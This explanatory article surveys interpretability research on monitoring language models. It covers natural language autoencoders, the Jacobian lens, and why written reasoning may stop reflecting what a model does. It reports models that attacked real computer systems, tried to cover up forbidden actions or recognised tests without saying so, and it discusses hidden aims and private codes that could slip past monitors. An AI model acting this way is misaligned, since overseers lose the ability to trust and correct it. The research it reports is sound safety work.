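Language model researchers have become less ambitious about explaining a whole network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar change a year later.

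Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break a network down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

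One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become a less useful guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and a partial account of what led to one action can be enough for that.

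One tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the model's activations h at one point and writes a short text.
2. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces new activations ĥ.
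3. Training adjusts both to make ĥ as close as possible to h.

The text is the only link between the two, so it has to carry information about the activations. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to choose the concepts in advance. Anthropic used it when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the activations indicated that the model was being tested, although the model had not said so. The team confirmed its findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had given harmful behaviour, and they did better with this tool than without it. These results address hidden aims, which the chess studies could not, though it is easier to find behaviour that researchers planted than to establish that a model has no hidden aims.

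Training rewards text that makes reconstruction possible, whether or not the text is true or understandable. The verbaliser could therefore, in principle, use ordinary words as a private code that the reconstructor learns to decode. "Lack" is a small example of a word that two models use in a way people don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative as training continued, which makes it unlikely that they are written entirely in code. But the reconstructor could still decode part of a text differently from how a person would read it.

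Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activations into individual words. It estimates how small changes in the activations would affect later stages of the calculation, then averages these estimates over many places in many texts. Some places give very noisy estimates, so an improved version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that produce poor readings. In preliminary tests, this version was better than the original at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

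The lens can only choose words already in the model's vocabulary, so a machine-only concept would appear as the closest existing words. An autoencoder is less limited because it can combine words into a description. Unusually poor reconstructions of certain activations would give researchers a reason to look there for concepts that words do not capture. A good reconstruction would be less informative, because researchers would still have to check whether a person who read the text could predict what the model did next.
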